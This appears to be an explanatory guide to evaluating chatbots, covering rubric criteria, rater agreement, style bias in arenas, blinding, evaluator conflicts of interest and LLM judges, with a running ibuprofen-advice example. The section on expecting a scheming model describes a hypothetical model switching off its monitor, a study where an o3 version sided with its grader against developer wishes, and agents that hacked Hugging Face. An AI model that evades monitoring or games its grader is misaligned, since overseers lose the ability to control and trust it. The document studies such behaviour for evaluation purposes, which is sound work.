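Even if physicians agreed on the criteria, the criteria could still be medically unsound. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the criteria of a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines. Of the 985 criteria that concerned medicine, the guidelines supported 881 (89%), contradicted 28 and did not cover 67. For the other nine, the guidelines acknowledged a lack of evidence or consensus. A language model did most of the checking, so the counts are approximate. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, criticizes HealthBench for not explaining why one criterion is worth more than another. A guideline can support the claim that ibuprofen affects the kidneys, but it can't be used to decide how many points an answer should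 get for mentioning this.

### Rewriting "Is this answer safe?"

The health team can now replace its question about the ibuprofen answer with four that raters can check against the text. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends that each criterion cover a single behaviour, so that a rater never has to give one verdict on two things:

1. Does the answer say that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure?
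2. Does it say that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when taken with some blood pressure tablets?
3. Does it tell the user to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking ibuprofen?
4. Does it recommend more than 1,200 mg a day, the usual limit without a prescription?

Suppose a chatbot replies: "Yes, ibuprofen is fine for a headache. Take 400 mg up to three times a day with food, for no more than three days. It can push your blood pressure up, so check it if you have a monitor at home." When asked whether this reply is safe, two patients say yes because it limits the dose and mentions blood pressure, but a pharmacist says no because it omits the risk to the kidneys. All three should answer yes, no, no and no to the four new questions.

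The team still has to turn those answers into a score. Suppose it asks two specialists to set the weights:

| Criterion | Met? | Equal weights | Heart specialist | Kidney specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | Yes | +1 | +5 | +2 |
| Says it can harm the kidneys | No | +1 | +3 | +5 |
| Says to ask a pharmacist or doctor first | No | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Recommends more than 1,200 mg a day | No | −1 | −10 | −10 |
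| Score | | 33% | 50% | 20% |

Everyone agrees on what the answer says, but with a pass mark of 50% it passes under the heart specialist's weights and fails under the others. The disagreement about safety is now about how to set the weights, not how to rate each answer. This is still an improvement, because the team can see the disagreement, settle it once and apply the decision to every answer.

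Points for good advice can offset the penalty for a serious error. An answer that gives all three pieces of advice but recommends 2,400 mg a day scores 67% with equal weights. The specialists' weights lower that to 0%, but in a longer rubric even a 10-point penalty could have little effect on the score. If the team would never accept such a dose, it should fail the answer outright, as FrontierCode does with its blockers.

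Choosing the criteria is also a judgment. The list doesn't mention stomach bleeding, and an answer could get full marks while telling the user to stop taking their blood pressure tablets for a week. The team can add a final question: "Does anything else in this answer put the user at risk? If so, quote it and explain why." This lets raters use their own judgment again, but the team can see where. For exams, Nagl suggests letting graders award up to a tenth of the points for things the rubric didn't foresee, if they give a written reason. For safety, it makes more sense to send the answer to a second pharmacist, because a tenth of the points may be too small a penalty for dangerous advice.

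### Trying out the questions and training the raters

The new criteria still leave gaps. Two careful raters could disagree about whether the answer "be careful if you have kidney problems" meets the second criterion, because it mentions the kidneys but not the combination with blood pressure tablets. A pilot can reveal such cases before they affect the results. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends that raters label a sample, that the team revise the instructions where they disagree, and that the same raters then label again. It advises, based on experience, that two rounds are usually enough. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which rule they relied on for each verdict as they work.

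Agreement often rises during a pilot. For *SciEval* (2026), a benchmark about science lessons, it rose from 60.6% to 89.7% after calibration. But the coders rescored the same 29 lessons, so they may have remembered their earlier decisions. New material gives a fairer test. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two raters classified psychological defences in four sets of ten conversations, meeting after each set to discuss disagreements and update their instructions. Kappa went from 0.50 to 0.43, then to 0.64 and 0.67, and the improvement lasted into the main study, where kappa was 0.64.

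Labelled examples also seem to help raters agree. In *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025), raters looked for lazy criticism in reviews of research papers. Better guidelines raised agreement (kappa) from 0.31 to 0.38 on the same passages, and it reached 0.52 on 50 new passages when the guidelines also contained labelled examples. Some of the second increase may have occurred because the new passages were easier.

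Other attempts to raise agreement achieved little. In *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), average kappa was 0.75 with the first version of the guidelines and 0.74 with a revised version, though on different texts. Experience alone may not help much either. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in some texts before and after a longer period of annotation. Their alpha was 0.319 before and 0.327 after. Experts improved slightly and non-experts didn't improve at all.

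A team can also raise agreement by narrowing the task. The raters for *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) looked for arguments that leave a premise unstated. Their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.02 in the first set to 0.45 in the third. Some of the improvement came after raters had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion. The sharper rise followed a new rule that restricted the task to controversial content. The restriction may be sensible, but the later figure measures agreement on a different task from the earlier one.

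Raters who train together may come to share an understanding that isn't in the written rules. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters all agreed on 62% of items. In the next round, a doctoral student replaced a professor and three-way agreement fell to 39%, mostly because the student disagreed with the other two. The student may have been less skilled, or the items harder, but the written rules weren't enough to make a new rater judge like the old ones.

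The health team could therefore run its pilot in two steps. First, the pharmacists rate 30 answers separately, discuss every disagreement and rewrite the criteria that caused them, adding an example of an answer that just meets each criterion and one that just misses it. They then rate 30 new answers, together with a pharmacist who took no part in the discussion and has only the written rules. If the newcomer agrees with the others about as often as they agree with each other, a new group of raters could probably use the rules too. With 30 answers, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a rise from 70% to 80% could be due to chance, and the team will learn more from the reasons for the remaining disagreements than from the percentage.

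After the pilot, the team should settle the rules and leave the pilot answers out of the final results. If it finds another unclear criterion during the main rating, it can still clarify that criterion, but it then has to re-rate the earlier answers using the new version. Otherwise, a difference between chatbots could come from the change in the rules.

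## Keeping irrelevant cues and interests out of the judgment

The pharmacists now have clear criteria, but they still see things the criteria don't cover. Chatbot A might put its warnings in bold under headings, while B gives the same warnings in two plain paragraphs. The pharmacists may also know that a famous company built B, or that their manager has already promised the board that A will save money. Any of these could shift their marks even if the wording of the advice stayed the same.

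### What a confident or tidy answer gains

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Tom Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They instructed language models to answer more or less assertively and had crowdworkers mark the errors. More careful checks showed that the crowdworkers missed factual errors more often when the tone was assertive.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) found that people rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Raters can easily see that an answer is short or clumsy, but they have to look up a false claim to catch it. Wu and Aji also tried scoring several qualities separately instead of using one overall mark. This improved the ratings given by models, especially for factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to those given by crowdworkers. A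 separate score for accuracy may do little if raters lack the time or knowledge to check the facts.

Presentation affects votes in arenas, public sites where a user sends a prompt to two unnamed models and picks the better answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After adjusting for which models wrote the answers and for the other features they measured, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning, which turns an even match into one with a 53% chance. For the same difference in vocabulary variety, the odds were 16.8% higher, or a 54% chance. These advantages are small in a single vote, but a model that uses bold in every answer has one in nearly every match.

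Bold text made less difference in conversations with several turns. Users in those conversations may have read more closely, but they also chose whether to continue, so they may have differed from other users or had different questions. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting.

An enthusiastic tone seems to matter less than the raw results suggest. At Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), the best-known site of this kind, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But when LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* controls for the models and the answers' length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone is only 0.0285, compared with 0.2381 for length. Much of that advantage probably comes from which models write enthusiastically and what else their answers contain.

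Professionals also prefer answers for reasons other than safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two answers without knowing which models had written them. The clinicians also scored answers for harmlessness and accuracy. They liked GPT-OSS-120B best, yet 18.0% of its harmlessness scores were failures, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which came second to last in preference. The published figures for 12 models imply a correlation of about −0.06 between preference and the failure rate, which is practically no relationship. One of the paper's graphs gives −0.61, which doesn't match those figures. The models did not all face the same cases, so the failure rates are not a fair safety ranking, but a team that wants to know about harm should ask evaluators about it specifically.

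### Hiding names and shuffling the order

Labels can change a judgment even when the text stays the same. In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people medical advice that supposedly came from a doctor, an AI system or a doctor working with AI. People rated identical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved. Tiffany Zhu and colleagues, in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, found that raters who couldn't tell AI-written texts from human ones preferred those labeled as human, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

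If the health team mixes pharmacists' answers with the chatbots', an "AI" label would put both chatbots at a disadvantage. Neither study tested company names, so it is less certain how names would affect a comparison of A with B, but hiding them takes almost no effort.

The team can replace each name with a random code, using a new code for every answer so that raters don't form an opinion of "chatbot 1". It should also remove logos and sentences in which a chatbot names itself. Some Arena users try to find out which model they are talking to, for instance by asking its name. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the site's filters remove votes from such conversations, which make up less than 4% of the total. For AI-made videos, the site counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names.

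Style can also reveal which chatbot wrote an answer. After reading fifty answers, a pharmacist may well recognise chatbot A by its headings. At the end, the team can ask the pharmacists to guess which answers came from the same chatbot and which company made it. If most of them guess correctly, the blinding has failed, and the team should report that with the results.

Randomising the order of answers helps keep raters' preference for the first one from favouring one chatbot over another. Suppose chatbots A and B are equally good, but raters choose the answer they see first 55% of the time. If A always comes first, it wins 55% of the comparisons. If A comes first in half of them, it wins 55% of that half and 45% of the other, or 50% overall. In a small test, tossing a coin for each pair could put A first 60 times out of 100, so it's better to put each chatbot first exactly half the time and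 randomise which questions fall into which half.

Order effects can be small. In the French data, the model listed as A won 49.94% of the votes, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. Judge models can be much more sensitive to order. When people rate answers one at a time, the team should still shuffle them, so that tiredness affects both chatbots equally.

### Adjusting a ranking for style

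A public arena can't ask every model to write in the same style, but it can adjust the results afterwards. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that started Chatbot Arena, explains the method. Like the HUMAINE ranking, an ordinary arena ranking gives each model a skill score. The adjusted version adds a term for style:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = skill of A − skill of B + γ × style difference

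The coefficient γ measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning. For length, the style difference is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total length, then standardized. Before standardization, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20 / 60, or 0.33. The regression estimates all the skill scores and coefficients together. It can separate a model's skill from the usual length of its answers because the same model sometimes writes more than its rival and sometimes less.

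In 2024, γ was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for lists, headings and bold text. If A and B have equal skill but A's answers are always one standard deviation longer, A wins 56% of the time. An unadjusted ranking would put A about 43 points ahead (on Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one). The adjusted ranking attributes those points to length and shows a tie.

The adjustment moves some models a long way:

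| Arena | Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | Mistral Medium (2508) | 2 | 15 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | Mistral Large (2512) | 3 | 24 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 |

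The 2024 figures adjust for length and formatting, and the French ones for formatting alone. When Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, and GPT-OSS-120B fell by 48. As with HUMAINE, ranks can exaggerate such changes, and the ordinary and fully adjusted scores still had a correlation of 0.931. But a buyer who considers only the top ten would see a rather different list.

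The choice of features matters as well. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes an arena that also adjusts for how long each answer took to load. A slow answer might lose votes however good it is, and an analysis of the text alone would not detect this.

### When style belongs in the score

Suppose B adds the missing kidney warning to its ibuprofen answer. The warning makes the answer longer, but it also makes it better. If longer answers generally win because they contain more of what people need, adjusting for length takes away some of the credit B has earned. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

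Elhassan and colleagues run into the same difficulty. They report that "surface" features explained clinicians' preferences slightly better than ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. But these features include length and the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. An incomplete answer about medicines can be dangerous, so the result is weak evidence that the clinicians chose on superficial grounds.

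If the adjustment removed only irrelevant influences, adjusted rankings should match independent tests of ability more closely than unadjusted ones. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both kinds of ranking with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ones measure capability better. They recommend publishing both versions. Arena does this for text, vision, search and document tasks. According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, the adjusted version was the default for text in October 2026. In August 2025, LMArena made the unadjusted ranking the default for search because style had a different effect there.

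Whether to remove a feature depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. If the team wants to know whether the advice is medically correct, bold text is irrelevant, and pharmacists can read every answer as plain text. If the team wants to know whether patients will notice the warning on a phone, the bold text is part of the test, so it should show patients the original layout and then ask what the answer told them to avoid, not which answer they liked.

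An experiment can separate the effects of layout and content better than a statistical adjustment can. The team could put 50 of A's answers into B's plain layout and have a pharmacist confirm that no advice has changed. Each rater would then see a random mix of original and plain versions, but never both versions of the same answer. Any consistent difference in ratings between the versions must come from the layout. Length is harder to test this way, because it's difficult to shorten an answer by half without losing something that matters.

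### Who has a stake in the result

Developers know their models best and can test them at any stage, but they lose the most from a bad result. Paid contractors bring a fresh view, although those hoping for more work have a reason not to upset the client. Independent bodies don't have that worry, but they usually need the developer's permission to test anything that isn't public.

That dependence can limit what they find. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what an outside evaluator may need, such as a version of the model without safeguards and details of its training data. Developers have commercial and security reasons to withhold these. An evaluator also needs to know which version it is testing, because a developer could provide a cautious version for the test and sell a more permissive one.

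A developer can also influence an outside review by limiting the questions it covers. In 2026, three researchers investigated for METR how OpenAI's AI agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that they spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the agents' message board. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training, so the review could describe accurately what the agents did without explaining why they did it.

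There is little direct evidence in AI that an evaluator's affiliation changes its results. Individual examples show how interests could distort an evaluation, but not by how much. The evidence is better in medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. AI companies may behave differently. For instance, Cognition's own model fell in the rankings when the company updated its coding benchmark. A direct test would have a developer, a contractor and an independent body separately evaluate the same models by the same rules, with all three committed in advance to publishing their results.

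Readers can check who paid for an evaluation, who chose the evaluator and who could stop publication. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which audits AI companies, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of their models. MINT Research reports that AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry could pool its funding for audits, or that companies could pay for an audit without choosing the auditor.

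### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer that can choose which scores to publish can improve its result without influencing any raters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and released only one. The audit counted 27 private Meta models in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

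Luck alone gives this strategy an advantage. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The average of the 27 scores will be about right, but the highest will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale with two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

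LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores have overlapping margins of error, so they are consistent with equal quality. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks the higher score benefits from this chance variation.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replies that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. Its estimate is plausible if the gain comes only from luck. With 3,000 votes between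 evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high.

New votes don't remove the advantage a company gets from choosing among versions that really differ. LMArena considers this a benefit, since it helps companies find their best model. But the version that arena voters like best may not be the best one for other purposes. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human preferences, and LMArena said in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. Willison objected that LMArena's first reply skipped the main problem, that companies could pick a winner and keep the other scores secret.

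LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Singh and colleagues disclose that Cohere employs many of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* and competes on the leaderboard. LMArena has an interest too, since its reputation depends on the ranking. It has since become a company and has promised to remain neutral.

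Since September 2025, the leaderboard has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes help correct scores that were high by luck, but they don't stop a company from testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of withdrawn versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. The health team can apply the same idea by asking each supplier how many versions it tested before choosing the one in its brochure.

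### Expecting to find a scheming model

Evaluators with no financial interest may still see what they expect. In the 1970s, several research groups reported that apes they had taught to sign were using language. Herbert Terrace, who led one of these projects, later studied videos of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim had mostly been imitating or responding to his teachers' signs.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare this episode with research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They argue that ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They see a risk of the same mistakes in scheming research.

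Suppose an evaluator tells a model to reach a goal at all costs, and the model switches off a program that monitors it. A researcher who expects scheming may see a secret plan, while a sceptic may see a model that took its instructions literally. The transcript alone can't show which is right. The evaluator needs a comparison, such as the same task without the words "at all costs", and a prediction written down before the test. Another person should then classify the transcripts without knowing which instructions the model received.

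One good reply to the comparison with apes is that an evaluator can run a model thousands of times and change one sentence at a time, which nobody could do with Nim. Another is that a rare event can matter for safety even if nobody agrees on how to describe the model's motives. A program that switches off its monitor once in a thousand runs is a problem whether or not it "intended" to deceive anyone. But the second reply supports reporting how often the behaviour occurs and under what conditions, which is much of what the critics want.

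A July 2026 study by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run, according to MINT Research. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a later version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. This is better evidence than a single striking transcript because it shows a change between versions. But it comes from one scenario, and a model may try to please its grader without having a long-term plan.

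Apollo argues that scheming could appear during training and then disappear from view before release, so outsiders should be able to test intermediate versions. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to disprove, because a clean result for the finished model is no longer strong evidence against it. The proposal helps by specifying where else to look. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers accepting the argument.

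### Hiding the test from the developer

If a developer sees the test questions in advance, it can train on them, as happened with the public coding tasks in SWE-bench. An outside evaluator who tests a model through the developer's service normally has to send the developer the questions. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but these are very valuable to a competitor.

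*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a way round this. Google DeepMind worked with AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the benchmark organisation MLCommons and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's operator.

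First, both sides approved the code that would run. They could hide sensitive parts of it from each other, but the hidden parts were supposed to use only approved functions that couldn't send data out. The hardware then produced cryptographic evidence that the enclave was running the approved code, and only after that did the encrypted questions and weights go in. AVERI used unpublished questions from MLCommons, and the Singapore institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, this is who could see what:

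| | Google DeepMind | AVERI and the Singapore institute |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Test questions | No | Yes, each its own set |
| Model's responses | No | Yes, each its own set |
| Which model was under test | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows how the pilot differs from a double-blind medical trial. In such a trial, neither the patients nor their assessors know who received the drug and who received the placebo, so their hopes can't influence the result. In the pilot, AVERI graded the responses knowing that they came from Google's model. The enclave hid the questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators, but it would not have stopped AVERI's staff from grading a borderline answer harshly if they had expected Gemini to be unsafe.

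The protection was also incomplete. MINT Research reports that running the model entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so some proprietary code remained, and the evaluators could not inspect all of the code or limit all of it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services signed and checked the evidence about what the enclave was running, so evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score. The pilot shows that the method can work on a commercial model, but gives the public no new information about how safe that model is.

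*AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a programme that also keeps test data away from developers. They can volunteer to have their models tested in a separate, controlled environment. The first three tasks use models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST published its plan in July 2026 and scheduled testing to begin in August. Secret data makes it harder to train for the test, but as in the Google pilot, any human grading would need its own blinding.

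The health team can combine both kinds of protection without an enclave. It can write new questions and keep them private until the test, although each supplier could still record them once its chatbot receives them. Someone who won't rate the answers can then collect them, replace the chatbots' names with codes, shuffle the order and keep the list that links codes to chatbots. The pharmacists finish their ratings and the team decides how to analyse them before anyone opens that list. If the manager who promised savings wants to exclude a question afterwards, the team can report the result with and without it.

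## Replacing human raters with language models

At three minutes per conversation, three pharmacists would each need 96 hours to rate the health team's 1,920 test conversations. A judge model could rate them all in an afternoon, and neither fatigue nor what the manager had promised the board would affect its ratings. But it would still apply somebody's standards, and it would apply the same ones to every conversation.

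### How a judge model produces a score

The team writes a prompt containing the criterion, the scale, the patient's question and the chatbot's answer, and asks the model for a score. The model writes a reply, often with a short explanation, and a program extracts the score. People shaped every part of this process. The pharmacists wrote the criterion, the team worded the prompt, and the model's developer chose its training text. The developer usually also trained the model on the preferences of earlier raters, who may have liked long or confident answers.

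In the four-part sum from the first section, a judge model counts as a single rater, and running it many times does not remove its rater effect. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had three judge models score about 450 transcripts from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.15 from Gemini 3 Pro, 4.06 from Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.43 from GPT-5.2. The pass mark was 4, so switching judges could make many transcripts fail even if the systems under test stayed the same. The judges agreed much more closely on which transcripts were best, with the other two judges' scores correlating with those of Opus at 0.72 and 0.77.

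A judge model removes the differences between raters by replacing them with a single rater. Its consistency can also be misleading. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judge models and about 541,000 judgments, found two commercially deployed judges that gave almost identical results on repeated runs but were strongly influenced by the order of the answers.

### Order and length

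Order bias seems to be fading in the best judge models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the two answers in 439 comparisons and found that judge models from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text and cost far less to run. All eight changed verdicts when the answers were swapped. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone also cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. A team that switches to a cheaper judge may therefore reintroduce order bias. It can guard against this by asking for each verdict in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins twice.

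The evidence on length is harder to interpret. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had judge models rank eight answers to each of 620 questions from US physicians. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Like human voters, these judges may have been rewarding the useful advice that longer answers often contain. *Reliability without Validity*, by contrast, reports only a tiny length bias in all 21 of its judges when they compared two answers under one set of instructions.

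To isolate the effect of length, Lukassen and colleagues pad an answer with extra words and check whether the verdict changes. They pad the worse answer in one test, which catches only judges that reward padding, and the better answer in another, which catches only judges that dislike it. The health team could run both tests on 50 pairs of its own answers.

### Preference for its own answers

Suppose chatbot A runs on the same model as the judge. The judge may favour A's answers because their style resembles its own. It may also share A's gaps in knowledge. If the model hasn't learned that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, the chatbot will leave out the warning and the judge won't detect the omission.

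The best model in a group ought to win most of its comparisons, so counting how often a judge picks its own answer doesn't measure self-preference bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to avoid this problem by using only answers of similar quality. Twenty models each answered 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

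Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders. A choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, the model also compared pairs of equally good answers by others, with one answer in each pair designated in advance. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates:

self-preference = share of own answers chosen − share of designated answers chosen

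These are five of the 20 results. The last column shows how often the model picked the right answer when one was clearly better.

| Judge | Own answer chosen | Baseline | Self-preference | Clear cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points | 82% |
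| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 | 51% |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Llama 3.2 3B was neutral only because it almost never gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, so a low bias score alone doesn't show that a model is a good judge.

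More capable models weren't fairer judges. Of the 13 models that got at least 80% of the clear cases right, only three had a bias of less than 8 points in either direction. Across all 20 models, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.17 between accuracy on clear cases and self-preference, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Yang and colleagues also found no clear link between self-preference and the quality of the models' own answers.

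The method depends on GPT-5 and Gemini correctly judging which answers are equally good. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groupings matched the models' for 79.8% of pairs in a deliberately hard sample. Where GPT-5 and Gemini underrated an answer, the model that wrote it could look biased for choosing it. The breakdown by type of task is less trustworthy than the totals. The figures for one Qwen model can't all be correct, because its self-preference is 12.4 points overall but at least 33 points in each of three categories that make up 86% of the tasks.

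Ansari and colleagues keep the answer fixed and change the judge, so they don't need equally good answers. They compare the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank seven other judges give it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals, but the other judges also put it first overall, so most of that success wasn't due to bias.

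Hiding the models' names, which helps with human raters, did very little here. On the same 200 questions, the average gap was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them showing. Removing the scoring criteria didn't help either. But the gap doesn't show which judge is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol might have noticed real strengths that the others missed, and the researchers had not finished the physician review that could settle this.

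Some apparent self-preference is ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses models of similar ability as stand-ins to adjust for mistakes that judges make on hard questions regardless of who wrote the answer. The adjustment removed nearly all the measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems, but most of the 11 models still showed it on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge.

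If a judge overlooks A's mistakes, the health team's comparison unfairly favours A, whether the judge recognises A's style or lacks the same knowledge. The safest choice is a judge from a company that built neither chatbot. If that isn't possible, asking the judge narrower questions may help. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but it fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average drop for the other three was much smaller.

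### Comparing the judge with people

Before relying on a judge model, researchers usually compare its scores with human ratings. Petrova and Burden did this for a test of how chatbots behave under pressure, such as when a user insists that a bad business plan is sound. They had 50 people rate 50 conversations, with five raters for each conversation. Claude Opus 4.5's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average human scores and were within one point of them for 84% of the conversations.

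A correlation of 0.84 still allows frequent disagreement about verdicts. When the researchers sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, Claude's score and the human average fell into the same category only 70% of the time. Correlation also doesn't measure severity, so a lenient judge could correlate perfectly with human raters and still pass answers that should fail.

The human raters disagreed mostly about borderline conversations, where their scores had a standard deviation of 1.01, compared with 0.67 for passes and 0.33 for failures. A high correlation can come largely from the easy cases at either end of the scale. Claude and the raters also gave different reasons for their scores. Each marked which listed faults and good points a conversation contained, and their overlap was only 0.11 for faults and 0.69 for good points, where 1 means identical choices. The health team wants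 to know which warning is missing as well as whether an answer fails, so it should compare reasons as well as scores.

Disagreement between people can make an automated judge look better than it is. Suppose five pharmacists give a disputed answer scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them differ by 2 points on average. A program that gives every answer a 3 without reading it would match their median on this one. Comparing the program's error of 0 with the pharmacists' average difference of 2 would make the program look better than a pharmacist.

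He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, looked for this mistake in three studies of judge models in software engineering. Their remedy is to hold out one human rater at a time and compare that person with the median of the others, so that people and the judge face a similar target. In one study, six people and GPT-4 rated how well 400 messages explained the reason for a change in code. These are the agreement figures (Krippendorff's alpha):

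| Messages | GPT-4 and the human median | People with one another | One person and the median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The 200 with most disagreement | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 scores 0.63 on the disputed messages under the usual comparison, while people score 0.40. Its lead shrinks to 0.06 against the fairer baseline and is no longer statistically significant. Over all 400 messages, GPT-4 falls slightly behind.

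A second distortion remains. The researchers selected the disputed items using the same ratings they then used to measure human agreement, so those ratings were bound to agree poorly, while the judge's scores played no part in the selection. To measure this effect, He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place for a set of code summaries and used the other two raters' disagreement to select the disputed ones. The person appeared to beat those raters by 0.48 in one programming language and 0.39 in the other. GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

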